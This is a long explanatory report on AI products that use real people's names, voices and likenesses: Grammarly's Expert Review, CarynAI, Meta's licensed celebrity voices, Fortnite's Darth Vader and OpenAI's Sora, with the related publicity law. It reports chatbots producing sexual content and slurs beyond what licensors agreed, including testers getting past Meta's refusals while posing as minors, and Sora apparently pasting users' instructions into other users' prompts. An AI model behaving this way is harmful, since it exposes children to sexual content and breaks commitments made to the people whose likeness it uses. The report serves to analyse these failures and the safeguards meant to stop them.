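Expert Review told a customer to sharpen an opening and used Angwin's name to recommend the advice. This is a problem for Superhuman because the comments were not about Angwin. A critic who writes that her openings are too slow is discussing her, and so is a comedian who parodies them. A court could protect the critic and the comedian and still rule against Superhuman.

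### Imitation without a name

If Superhuman relaunched the feature with the same comments but no names, Angwin would lose her simplest argument, and the outcome would depend on whether something else in the product identified her.

In California, a performer can have a claim against an imitation that uses neither their name nor their recording. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Midler declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had permission to use the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her recording. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the federal appeals court for California held that section 3344 did not apply, because the voice in the commercial was somebody else's. But it allowed her claim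 under the common law, which forbids deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

*White v. Samsung* (1992) went further. Samsung ran an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the television show that Vanna White co-hosted. The robot did not have her face, and the court held that it was not a "likeness" under section 3344. But the court let her common-law claim proceed because the wig, gown and board together left little doubt whom Samsung meant. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that the ruling gave celebrities control over anything that reminded the public of them.

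New York has no common-law right of publicity, so a claim there must rest on the state's statute, which covers name, portrait, picture, likeness and voice. The statute can still apply to imitation. Jacqueline Onassis won an injunction in 1984 against a Dior advertisement that used a lookalike, and more recently a federal court applied the statute to cloned voices.

In that case, two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, alleged that anonymous clients had hired them through the freelance site Fiverr, for $1,200 and $400, and assured them that the recordings were for limited purposes. The clients turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech, and Lovo offered clones of the two voices to its customers under invented names. Judge Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, let the actors' contract claim go ahead, along with their claims under New York's civil rights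 and consumer protection laws. He dismissed their federal trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright in a sound recording does not stop anyone from making a new recording that sounds similar. The decision came before trial, so Oetken assumed that the actors' allegations were true.

Lovo closely reproduced the actors' voices without using their names, while Superhuman used the writers' names and reproduced very little else about them. New York's statute can cover both products because it lists both names and voices.

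### Style and simulated judgement

The statute does not list a person's way of writing or thinking, and Angwin's public complaint is largely about her way of thinking. She wrote in The New York Times that Superhuman was selling "a deepfake of my mind". Her lawsuit relies on a more traditional wrong, the use of her name to sell something.

A prose style could in theory identify its author, as Midler's voice identified her, but few styles would in practice. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, strangers were poor at judging who had written what. Most of Grammarly's customers know Angwin no better than those strangers knew the writers, and an unsigned comment telling them to "clarify the 'so what'" would not bring her to mind. Hemingway might have a better claim than Angwin, if he were alive, because readers can recognise an imitation of his style without being told whose it is.

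There are good reasons not to protect style in general. Writers learn by imitating other writers, and an editor trained by Angwin will probably edit somewhat as she does. Brewer argued that a service that edits documents to follow the rules in Strunk and White's *The Elements of Style* should need no permission from the authors' heirs, because nobody owns the rules, and that with some care it could even mention the book.

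Judgement is harder to classify because it can be valuable without being recognisable. Suppose a company obtained ten years of Angwin's edits and trained a model to catch the weaknesses in a draft that she would catch. The product could replace her at work without using her name, and the right of publicity would probably give her no remedy. She might have a copyright claim over the edits, or a contract claim if she had supplied them under an agreement. Expert Review captured almost none of her judgement, but it exposes Superhuman to a strong claim because it displayed her name.

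Customers use a name to decide whom to trust and whom to blame. A student who gets a bad mark after following "Angwin's" advice may think less of Angwin, as she points out in her complaint, and Angwin has no chance to correct the advice. A model that edits well without using her name may take work from her, but customers have no reason to blame her for its mistakes.

Tony Robbins, the motivational speaker, sued in 2025 over chatbots that offered coaching in his name without his permission. His case combines the two harms because he sells coaching himself, so an unauthorised chatbot can damage his reputation if its advice is bad and take his customers if its advice is good. Angwin's lost income is harder to measure because she does not sell writing tips by subscription. Jason Isbell and several other musicians have filed a proposed class action that accuses the music generator Suno of extracting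 and exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. If it succeeds, it could extend protection well beyond names.

Newton observes that anyone can paste a draft into an ordinary chatbot and have it edited in his style without anyone asking or paying him. He still considers Expert Review worse, though by less than he would like, because Superhuman turned this general ability into a product and charged for it. Expert Review's software also chose Newton without the customer asking for him, whereas a chatbot user chooses him.

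### What an opt-out changes

With an opt-out, the provider can use a person's name until that person objects, while an opt-in requires the person's agreement first. For someone who knows about the product and has firm views, the difference may be a few months of unwanted use. It matters far more for people who say nothing, because under an opt-out the provider can keep using their names.

Most of the people named in Expert Review could not have objected in time, because Superhuman had not told them. Customers couldn't search for a particular name, so even a writer who suspected they were included had no reliable way to check. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* pointed out that an opt-out was little help to writers who had died. The AI systems that Ren tested were less strict when a person had said nothing than when the person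 had refused, and an opt-out makes that weakness company policy by treating silence as consent.

California's statute requires "prior consent" and New York's requires written consent "first obtained", so silence does not count as consent under either. An email address for objections meets neither requirement, however quickly the company responds. Removing a writer who objects also does not pay them for past use or take their work out of the underlying models, which Superhuman does not control.

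Opt-outs make sense in some settings, such as search engines, which could not function if they had to ask every author before listing a page. Mehrotra, who used to run product at YouTube, compared the problem with Content ID, the system that lets copyright holders find their material in other people's uploads and claim the advertising money. The cases differ because strangers upload the videos to YouTube, which cannot know in advance what they contain, whereas Superhuman's own software put the names on the comments.

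Grammarly could also have afforded to ask first. After Wes Fenlon, a writer at PC Gamer, found that Grammarly had used his name, a second AI company asked his permission to do something similar and offered him $2,000, according to *First Grammarly cloned me without permission*. At that price, 500 writers would cost $1 million, and *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* puts Grammarly's claimed revenue at $700 million a year. Some writers would refuse, so the list of experts would be shorter and less famous.

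Writers who accept can also shape the result. Kaag spent 30 hours recording commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind, whose chatbot delivers his words verbatim to people reading the book. Superhuman now has a store where experts can build their own agents and keep a share of the revenue under a 70/30 split. Under either arrangement, a writer who dislikes the terms can turn them down before a customer sees any advice in their name.

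## Licensed voices that users took beyond what was agreed

People who agree to terms beforehand still depend on the provider to keep to them. Three products released between 2023 and 2025 used voices with permission from the person or their family. All three produced speech that the person or family had not agreed to, mostly because users prompted it.

### CarynAI

In May 2023 Caryn Marjorie, a 23-year-old influencer with a large following on Snapchat, released CarynAI, a chatbot of herself, with the startup Forever Voices. Fans paid $1 a minute to exchange text and voice messages with it. Sternlicht (2023) reports in *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users* that the developers combined 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos with OpenAI's GPT-4, and that the first 1,000 users brought in $71,610 in a week.

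The terms between Marjorie and Forever Voices are not public, so her statements to reporters are the best evidence of what she authorised. In Newshub's *Caryn Marjorie says her 'AI girlfriend' digital twin has gone rogue* (2023), she describes a chatbot that was supposed to be "flirty and fun" but not pornographic. She also called it a "virtual girlfriend", and it is hard to tell from the two descriptions together where the chatbot should stop.

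Many users wanted sexual conversation, and CarynAI provided it. Accounts differ on who started it. According to Newshub, a Fortune reporter found that the chatbot encouraged sexual encounters but did not initiate them. Researchers writing on the website The Conversation say it did initiate them, and quote an explicit invitation they received. The reporter and the researchers may have used it at different times. If the researchers' experience was typical, the chatbot as well as its users took conversations beyond what Marjorie wanted.

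Within weeks of the launch, Marjorie said her team was working around the clock to stop the sexual content. CarynAI briefly closed to new customers that May, but Sternlicht connects this with death threats against Marjorie and a surge of attention. Police later arrested the chief executive of Forever Voices for attempted arson, which interrupted the service. Marjorie then sold the rights to her digital self to another startup, BanterAI, which aimed for a friendlier and less romantic character. Users still brought their darker fantasies to it, and it still played along. She closed that version in early 2024, feeling she had lost control of it.

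She had more power than most people in her position because she had helped to make the chatbot, read its chat logs, and could move to another company. But she could not correct individual replies as they went out, and according to The Conversation, Forever Voices kept running its own version of her after she had moved to BanterAI.

### Meta's celebrity voices

*Meta bids millions for celebrity voices in AI race* (Shaw, 2024) reported that Meta's talks with Judi Dench, Awkwafina and Keegan-Michael Key repeatedly stopped and restarted over the terms of use. Meta wanted the voices for many uses over a fixed term on a single project, and the actors' representatives wanted stricter limits. By September 2024, Meta had signed all three, along with John Cena and Kristen Bell (BBC, *Dame Judi Dench and John Cena to voice Meta AI chatbot*).

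The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) puts the price of the celebrity voice deals at up to seven figures. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reports that Meta assured the celebrities it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit discussions. *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they’re happy to make things* (Nusca, 2025) describes this as a contractual restriction. The contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether the assurance was a binding term or something Meta's negotiators said to close the deals.

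Over several months starting in January 2025, the Journal's reporters held hundreds of test conversations with user-built chatbots and with Meta's own assistant, which can speak in the licensed voices. They asked for romantic and sexual scenarios, sometimes while posing as minors. The assistant often refused or changed the subject, but the testers regularly got past its refusals. It produced a graphic sexual scenario in Cena's voice for a tester who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. Chatbots using the celebrity voices also described romantic encounters while speaking as characters the actors had played, including Bell's Princess Anna from Disney's *Frozen*.

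The Journal found that the licensed voices talked about sex as readily as the others. If Meta had put a working rule on those voices, they should have been more restricted than the default voice.

The Journal traces the behaviour to Meta's decision to exempt romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Meta's chatbot had proved harder to provoke than its rivals at a hacker conference in 2023, but also duller, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had reportedly complained that the team was being too cautious. If this account is right, the exemption was probably in force when Meta gave the actors its assurance.

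Meta called the Journal's tests "manufactured", but it changed its products after seeing the results. It sharply curbed explicit audio in the licensed voices and stopped accounts registered to minors from using its assistant for sexual role-play. The Journal does not date these changes exactly. The voices had been available since September 2024, so the problem had probably existed for months. Meta's staff had already warned about the role-play.

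None of the actors objected in the Journal's article. Bell's spokesman declined to comment, and representatives for Cena and Dench did not respond. Disney said that it would never authorise such scenarios for its characters and demanded that Meta stop. Politicians treated the matter as a child safety issue. A U.S. Senate (2025) letter to Zuckerberg condemned the sexual conversations and mentioned the celebrity voices, and the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) named the Bell, Dench and Cena personas in a letter to the company.

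An actor in this position could sue for breach of contract if the assurance was a term of her contract. She might also have a claim under the right of publicity, because a licence is a defence only for the uses it covers. But the conversations take place between Meta and its users, so she would learn of a breach only if a user passed on a recording.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader that players could recruit and talk to in its game Fortnite. The character used Google's language model Gemini and voice technology from ElevenLabs. It spoke in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader in the films and had died the previous year.

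Jones had approved the use of archive recordings to recreate his voice, according to The Express Tribune's *SAG-AFTRA files complaint against Fortnite over AI use*. His family approved its use in Fortnite and said, in a statement published by The Walt Disney Company, that he had wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing Darth Vader. Disney promised a "strong focus on transparency, consent, and safety". Players under 13 needed a parent's permission to talk to Vader, and anyone could report what the character said.

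Players got Fortnite's AI Darth Vader to swear on the first day. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes one clip in which a player swore at Vader and Vader swore back, and another in which Vader appeared to use an anti-gay slur. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reports that players also got him to use racist slurs.

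In GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, Epic says that it released a fix within 30 minutes and that the swearing should not happen again. The figure is the company's own, and it does not show that one fix dealt with everything players later tried. Still, Epic was far quicker than Meta. One likely reason is that Fortnite players record their games and post the funny parts, so Epic and the family could see the problem almost as soon as it arose. Most users would not share a sexual conversation with a chatbot in Cena's voice.

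The family's agreement is not public either, so it is unclear whether they could have had Vader switched off. They may not have needed to, because Epic had its own reasons to act quickly. Its game was popular among children, and Disney was its partner.

It is less clear that Jones himself had agreed to his voice being used in conversation. When a studio recreates an actor's voice for a film, a writer decides the lines and a director can reject a bad take. In Fortnite, nobody approved the lines before players heard them. Jones's permission to recreate his voice may have been broad enough to allow this, but a person could reasonably agree to scripted lines and refuse to let an AI answer millions of strangers in his voice.

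### Turning a promise into a rule

Dench's contract with Meta does not bind Meta's users, who signed nothing with her, or the language model, which cannot be a party to a contract. The contract affects the model's reply only if someone has put its terms into the hidden prompt, the training or the surrounding software. Otherwise, Dench may be able to claim damages afterwards, but the user still hears the reply. Even a ranking of instructions like OpenAI's chain of command can protect a restriction only if someone has passed it on to the model.

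Meta reportedly promised actors that their licensed voices would not take part in sexually explicit discussions. Keeping that promise requires a definition of "sexually explicit" that matches what the actors understood. A team that followed Meta's general policy, with its exemption for romantic role-play, could still break the promise.

Engineers must then decide where to enforce the rule. They can write it into the hidden prompt, which is quick, but the model may not follow it through a long conversation. They can train the model to avoid such talk, but that takes more work and may change how it behaves in every voice, including with adults for whom Meta wants to allow romantic role-play. Or, if the system writes each reply as text before speaking it, they can add a second program that checks the text and either blocks it or has a stock voice read it.

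A check of this kind suits a licensed voice well because it can be strict for that voice alone. But it adds some delay and catches only what its designers thought to look for. A filter for swearing would stop Vader from cursing at a player but not from insulting the player cruelly in clean language. The designers also have to leave Vader some menace, because Disney licensed him as a villain.

To find out whether any of this works, the provider should have people try to break the rule in each licensed voice before release, and again whenever it changes the model or relaxes a policy. Meta did test its chatbots. The Journal quotes an internal note in which an employee warned that the AI would break its own rules within a few prompts, even with a user who said they were 13. But Meta does not seem to have required its staff to fix such failures before adding a licensed voice to the product. It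 could evidently restrict those voices separately, because it did so after the Journal contacted it.

A better contract would address these steps as well as the result. It could require the provider to share test results, report failures, repair them within a set time and withdraw the voice if the repair fails. Audits are harder to arrange. Marjorie could read CarynAI's logs, which contained other people's intimate confessions. According to Disney, Epic does not store the audio or transcripts of conversations with Vader. That is good for the children who talk to him, but it means Jones's family have to rely on players' reports and clips posted online.

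More people are also writing the instructions. Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*, in an April 2026 update, reports that Epic now lets people who build their own Fortnite worlds add talking AI characters. If Epic offered them a licensed voice, it would have to build the actor's restrictions into the tool, because it could not count on thousands of amateur designers to copy those restrictions into their prompts.

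### California's AB 2602

California has a law on the wording of such permissions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2602 in September 2024 at the headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. It applies to contracts for personal or professional services, and it makes a clause on digital replicas unenforceable if three conditions all hold:

- The clause allows a replica of the person's voice or likeness to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
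- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. (A vague clause can survive if the uses fit the terms of the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.)
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a document the person signed or initialled, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers digital replicas.

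The law covers new performances that a producer records on or after 1 January 2025, so it can apply to contracts signed before then. It is less certain whether the law covers a chatbot's live spoken reply that nobody records.

AB 2602 mainly protects a performer who signs a studio's standard form without advice and discovers years later that it gave away the rights to her voice. It would probably do little for Dench or Cena, who presumably had lawyers. It also covers only whether the permission is valid. A contract that names the product, describes the conversations and forbids sexual content satisfies the statute even if the provider never tests the chatbot. The performer would have a clear promise to enforce, but she would still have to discover the breach and go to court.

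### The union's terms and its charge over Vader

SAG-AFTRA has tried to get more through collective bargaining. Its January 2024 agreement with Replica Studios, a voice technology company, required performers' consent for each new project and limited how long a company could use a replica without paying again. The union had also agreed terms with Meta by August 2024, according to Shaw, but those terms did not prevent the failures the Journal found.

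Digital replicas were the main obstacle to settling the union's strike against video game companies, which began in July 2024. Members ended the strike a year later by approving a new Interactive Media Agreement with 95% of the vote. Comics Beat, a news site, reports that the agreement requires consent and disclosure for replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. This power is unusual because most licences give performers no way to stop production once they have signed. But it applies only during a strike, so a performer could not use it just because her replica had started swearing.

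Later agreements have gone further. SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) announces additional AI protections in the union's film and television contracts. In the UK, Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026) reports on a November deal under which producers get permission for a specific project and can no longer rely on "blanket consent". The deal would help an actor who had agreed to a scripted film and then found the studio using her voice in a live game, but it would not have helped with Vader's swearing, which happened within the project that Jones's family had approved.

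The Vader voice led to a formal complaint, though for a different reason. On 19 May 2025, three days after the character appeared, SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes. The charge was against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. SAG-AFTRA said it supported the right of estates to control digital replicas, but objected that Llama had replaced human work without notice or bargaining, including the work of actors who had matched Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in games.

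Jones's family could license his voice, but they could not waive the bargaining rights of the actors who used to imitate it. A union victory might have led to negotiations over those actors' pay or future work, but it would not necessarily have changed what Vader could say.

The charge appears to have ended without a ruling. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) reports that the union withdrew it at the end of July, soon after members approved the new agreement. The report relies on posts on X, and neither side had confirmed the withdrawal at the time, so any link between it and the agreement is a guess.

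### Whether licensors accept the risk

A provider might reply that anyone who licenses a voice for live conversation knows some users will try to make it say something vile. No safeguard stops all of them, and the fee is partly payment for that risk. An actor who cannot tolerate any misuse, the provider would say, should license the voice only for scripted lines.

This argument has some force, particularly for Marjorie, who sold a virtual girlfriend by the minute and so earned more when users stayed longer. Sternlicht, who covered the launch, thought the team should have anticipated sexual language because it would attract many of the customers. But foreseeing that users will ask for sex is different from agreeing that the chatbot may offer it. Marjorie's original decision also can't justify Forever Voices running its version after she had taken her likeness elsewhere.

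The argument is much weaker for Meta. If the company assured the actors that it would keep their voices out of explicit conversations, it took on that risk itself, since the assurance would otherwise have been pointless. Meta also described the Journal's tests as an extreme case that hardly any real user would reproduce, which may be true of the worst transcripts. But the Journal's sources said that people mainly used Meta's AI personas for companionship, often with romantic overtones, and the company had deliberately loosened its rules to allow romantic role-play. An actor who accepts that a determined user will occasionally defeat a safeguard does not necessarily accept a policy that permits what the company told her it would prevent.

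The Vader case is the most favorable to the provider. Jones's family knew that players would talk to the character live, and Epic had some safeguards and responded quickly when they failed. A few hours of swearing from a fictional villain probably did little harm to Jones's reputation, though the slurs are harder to dismiss. However, the family accepted the risk on his behalf, and how much authority relatives should have to do that is a separate question.

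The provider should generally bear most of the risk, because it can do the most to reduce it. The provider writes the instructions, chooses the safeguards and decides when the product is ready, while the licensor usually sees none of this. It seems fair for a licensor to bear the risk that remains after competent testing, if the provider has told her how often the safeguards fail and she can withdraw if they get worse. By this standard, Meta would have had to show Dench's representatives, before releasing her voice, the kind of test conversations that the Journal published seven months later.

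## Sora: limits set by the person shown and objections from families

OpenAI's video app Sora, which ran from 30 September 2025 to 26 April 2026, let anyone who joined record their own face and voice, choose who could use them, list what they refused to appear in, and see and delete the resulting videos. By contrast, Judi Dench could not see what Meta's users did with her voice and had no setting to limit it. Within days of the app's launch, users were also making videos of dead celebrities, who could not use Sora's controls, and several families objected.

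### How the likeness feature worked

Sora turned a written description into a realistic ten-second video with sound. OpenAI at first called the feature for putting real people into these videos "cameos". It renamed the feature "characters" after the company Cameo won a legal challenge, according to iAfrica.

Suppose a teacher, Nadia, wants her friends to be able to put her in their videos.

1. She records herself. The app has her film her face from several angles and speak. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes this as a one-time step that verifies her identity and captures her likeness. The programmer Willison (2025) adds that she has to read out a sequence of numbers, so a stranger could not easily enrol her from old holiday footage.
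2. She chooses who may use the likeness. OpenAI's *Characters* lists four options: only herself, people she approves, mutual followers, or everyone.
3. She writes instructions. At launch these mostly concerned appearance, and the example in OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) was a request always to wear a fedora. Users soon made people voice political views opposite to their own, and OpenAI added restrictions on content. 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* gives two examples: "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary" and "don't let me say this word".
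4. She checks what others make. Every video with her likeness is visible to her, including drafts that nobody has published.
5. She deletes or revokes. She can remove any draft or published video that shows her, and withdraw access at any time.

By March 2026 she could also turn on a "Strict mode" for users she did not follow. It limited changes to her appearance, kept her out of embarrassing scenes and held traits such as her gender presentation and religion roughly constant. She therefore did not have to anticipate every insult and write a rule against it.

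### Her instructions against other people's

Nadia bans political commentary in videos that use her likeness, and her friend Owen asks Sora for a video in which she endorses a candidate for mayor. Her ban would have no authority under OpenAI's chain of command for text models, but in Sora it should override his request. OpenAI gave her a place to enter instructions and applied them to everyone who used her likeness, so she did not need to be present or know about Owen's request.

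OpenAI's rules took priority over Nadia's. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes software that checks the prompt before generation, then the video frames and a transcript of the audio. A separate model, trained to reason about content policies, also reviews the finished video. These checks looked for nudity, graphic violence and material that could help a fraudster, even when the person shown had consented. Nadia could add restrictions on how Sora used her likeness, but her consent could not lift OpenAI's restrictions, including the one on nudity.

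OpenAI tested these checks with thousands of prompts designed to defeat them. The checks caught 98.4% of prohibited sexual videos that used someone's likeness and 95.5% of prohibited political persuasion. Ordinary users would presumably have gotten past them less often than the testers did. The system card has no comparable figure for personal restrictions, which OpenAI added after the launch.

The restrictions were probably less reliable than the choice of who may use a likeness. Software can easily check whether Owen is on Nadia's list. But if he asks for a scene where she complains about school closures, a model has to classify the scene as political commentary or not.

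The way Sora handled preferences in its first days is another reason for doubt. Willison reports that Theo Browne found Sora apparently pasted the text of a person's preferences straight into other users' prompts. Browne entered "Every character speaks Spanish. None of them know English at all", and the characters in a video made with his likeness spoke Spanish. Another of his instructions made everyone except him less than three feet tall.

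Browne's instructions went too far because they controlled people who had nothing to do with his likeness. Nadia's ban on politics might have failed to control even her own depiction. If Sora pasted it into the same prompt as Owen's request, the model would have received conflicting instructions and might have followed Owen's. It would be safer to keep her text separate, apply it only to her depiction and check the finished video against it. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, said the company was working to make the restrictions more robust.

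### What the controls could not reach

Nadia could see Owen's draft, but OpenAI describes no step requiring him to wait for her approval. If he published it at midnight, it could circulate until she woke up. OpenAI blocked downloads of drafts that showed her and put a watermark on published videos, but according to 9to5Mac, some people quickly found ways to remove it. Deleting the video from Sora would not remove copies on other sites. OpenAI kept search tools that could trace a video back to Sora, which might help Nadia prove where a copy came from, but the other site would still have to agree to take it down.

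Revoking permission stopped new videos, but OpenAI describes removing existing ones as a separate power, so Nadia would have to do that too. A teacher with six friends on the app could manage this. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul opened his likeness to the public, and Rosenberg reports in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that the resulting videos drew more than a billion views in six days. Paul jokingly threatened to sue, then announced he was an investor in OpenAI, so he may have been happy with the attention. Someone who had opened their likeness to everyone and regretted it would have had a great many videos to delete.

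At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people, but it later allowed a form of imitation that did not require the person to take part. *Creating with Sora safely*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, says that users could make videos from photos of family and friends after attesting that the people shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos than to those made with characters. But the document describes the right to see and delete other people's drafts only in connection with characters, so a person who had never joined Sora might not find out that a video of them existed.

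Martin's case shows how weak an attestation of consent can be. He agreed only to a storytelling chatbot. At launch, Sora could hardly have depicted him, because a text prompt could not have conveyed what he looked like. Once Sora accepted photos, Ruth could have made a video of him saying anything the content rules allowed, if she was willing to falsely attest that he had consented.

### The objections of October 2025

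OpenAI launched Sora with a promise to block depictions of public figures who had not recorded a likeness, but in practice it applied this only to living people. Users made videos of Michael Jackson performing stand-up comedy and Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* describes fake footage of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes.

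On 7 October, Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people on Instagram to stop sending her AI videos of him, writing "It's NOT what he'd want" (Axios, *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage*, 2025). George Carlin's daughter, Kelly Carlin-McCall, was getting emails about videos of her father every day and called the effort to fight them "overwhelming, and depressing". Williams had already restricted the use of his likeness through a trust, and Carlin's estate had already sued over an AI imitation of his comedy. Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice agreed with Zelda Williams, writing on X, "I concur concerning my father" (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*).

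OpenAI responded on 8 October that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it not to use their likeness. On 16 October it issued a joint statement with King's estate that dropped the word "recently". According to the Christian Post's *OpenAI blocks user generated videos of Martin Luther King Jr*, OpenAI and the estate said that the company had paused videos of King "at King, Inc.'s request" while it strengthened its guardrails for historical figures, and that other estates could make similar requests.

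OpenAI agreed to take down the King videos, according to Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, but UATL's *King estate joins OpenAI to curb deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) reported that existing ones were still available across social media.

Sora users had been able to generate the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, although he had not opted in. He reported this to SAG-AFTRA. Four days after the King statement, OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations" in a joint statement, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI said it had strengthened its guardrails and promised to respond quickly to complaints. Talent agencies joined the statement, and the parties endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas.

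Sora already had the default Cranston wanted, but the software had failed to apply it. He also had a union and an agency to press his case. An unknown actor with the same complaint could have used Sora's reporting button, but only if she had found the video. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material. The union's president, Sean Astin, welcomed the opt-in policy but wanted the protections "enshrined in law".

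### Different defaults for the living and the dead

By late October, OpenAI's published position on public figures had changed twice for the dead and not at all for the living.

| Person shown | At launch | From 8 October | From 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living public figure | Blocked unless they opt in | Blocked unless they opt in | Blocked unless they opt in |
| Recently dead public figure | Allowed | Allowed until a representative objects | Allowed until a representative objects |
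| Older historical figure | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed until a representative objects |

OpenAI defended its treatment of the dead by citing "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures". This argument has some merit, because a history teacher who wants a video of Abraham Lincoln explaining the Emancipation Proclamation cannot get Lincoln's consent. If Sora had required permission for every dead person, users could not have made videos about much of history.

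But the free speech argument does not explain why Sora blocked living politicians. People have at least as strong an interest in satirising a sitting senator as in satirising King. OpenAI's rules let its text models write Senator Hale's mock speech about potholes, but Sora would not have shown her giving it until she had recorded herself for the app.

US law protects the dead less than the living, which may explain the difference. OpenAI did not give this as its reason, but its default put the weakest protection where it faced the least legal risk. Another possible reason is that viewers can easily mistake a realistic video for a genuine one, particularly after somebody removes the watermark. That would justify stricter rules for video than for text, but it applies to fake footage of King as well, so it seems a weaker explanation.

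A family's right to object is still an opt-out, like Grammarly's. Rosenberg complains that OpenAI left estates to search the internet for misuse it could have prevented. OpenAI had a somewhat better excuse than Grammarly, because a company can email a living journalist but may not know who represents someone who died decades ago. That excuse holds for obscure historical figures but not for King, whose estate is easy to identify because it is a corporation that bears his name.

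OpenAI could also have blocked only disrespectful videos of King. The estate's complaint, as the joint statement describes it, concerned "disrespectful depictions", and a classroom video of King explaining a boycott would presumably have been less offensive than one of him shoplifting. This narrower block would have preserved more speech, but OpenAI would have had to decide what counts as disrespect, and comedians and families would often have disagreed with its decisions. The pause blocked both kinds of video, so OpenAI didn't have to make those decisions.

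### Who may object, and for how long

OpenAI accepted requests from "authorized representatives" and estate owners, who are not necessarily close relatives. Zelda Williams and Kelly Carlin-McCall spoke as daughters, but under this wording a daughter's objection has no effect unless she also holds the rights or represents whoever does. Bernice King, who heads the King Center, objected publicly about a week before the pause, but the joint statement attributes the pause to a request from the estate's company, King, Inc.

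OpenAI's statement did not specify what proof a representative needed or what would happen if two heirs disagreed, for example if one of Carlin's relatives wanted to license his likeness and another wanted to block it. Following whoever holds the legal rights would give OpenAI a clear person to deal with, but that person may have a financial interest in saying yes. Megan Morrone of Axios suggested that OpenAI was showing families they might earn money indefinitely from a dead relative's likeness, with OpenAI taking a cut. The rule did not require a representative to follow, or even consider, what the dead person had wanted.

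The rule also helped only people on whose behalf someone made a request. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that one video showed King wrestling with Malcolm X, whose daughter Ilyasah Shabazz questioned the developers' "morality, conscience, and care". The pause on King did not extend to Malcolm X, whose estate would have had to make its own request. Zelda Williams had asked more broadly for people to stop doing this "to everyone even". A family without a lawyer or press coverage might not have known that it could ask. Because OpenAI framed its policy around public figures, it is unclear whether Ruth could have used it on Martin's behalf.

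OpenAI did not tell Axios what it meant by "recently deceased". When Sora launched, Williams had been dead for eleven years, Carlin for seventeen and King for fifty-seven. If OpenAI used the forty-year limit in New York law, the term would cover Williams and Carlin but not King. California's seventy-year limit would cover all three, but not Albert Einstein, who died in April 1955, seventy years and five months before the launch.

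Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, but with one, families at least know whether the limit applies to them. A limit makes sense because the people who knew and loved the dead person eventually die too, and because the public's interest in discussing that person as history tends to grow. Bernice King is still alive, so the first reason supports treating her father's death as more recent than its date suggests.

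OpenAI never had to define "recently" as a number, because it dropped the word when it reached its agreement with King's estate. After that, the limit depended in practice on whether anyone could show that they represented the person. This favours figures with a well-run estate over those who died at the same time without one, and sets no obvious end to a family's control.

### After the app closed

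The Sora app and its controls no longer operate. On 24 March 2026, a day after publishing an updated account of Sora's safeguards, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled outside developers' access to end on 24 September. In November 2026, OpenAI's page introducing Sora 2 still described the product as no longer available.

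OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the company will "permanently delete any data associated with your use of Sora" after any final export period ends. That should include the recordings people made of their faces and voices. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that it has deleted the data.

Users could export the content they had created. Owen's export might well include videos of Nadia, which she could no longer see or delete in the app once it closed. After the announcement, critics cited in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) objected that people harmed by Sora's videos still had no redress.

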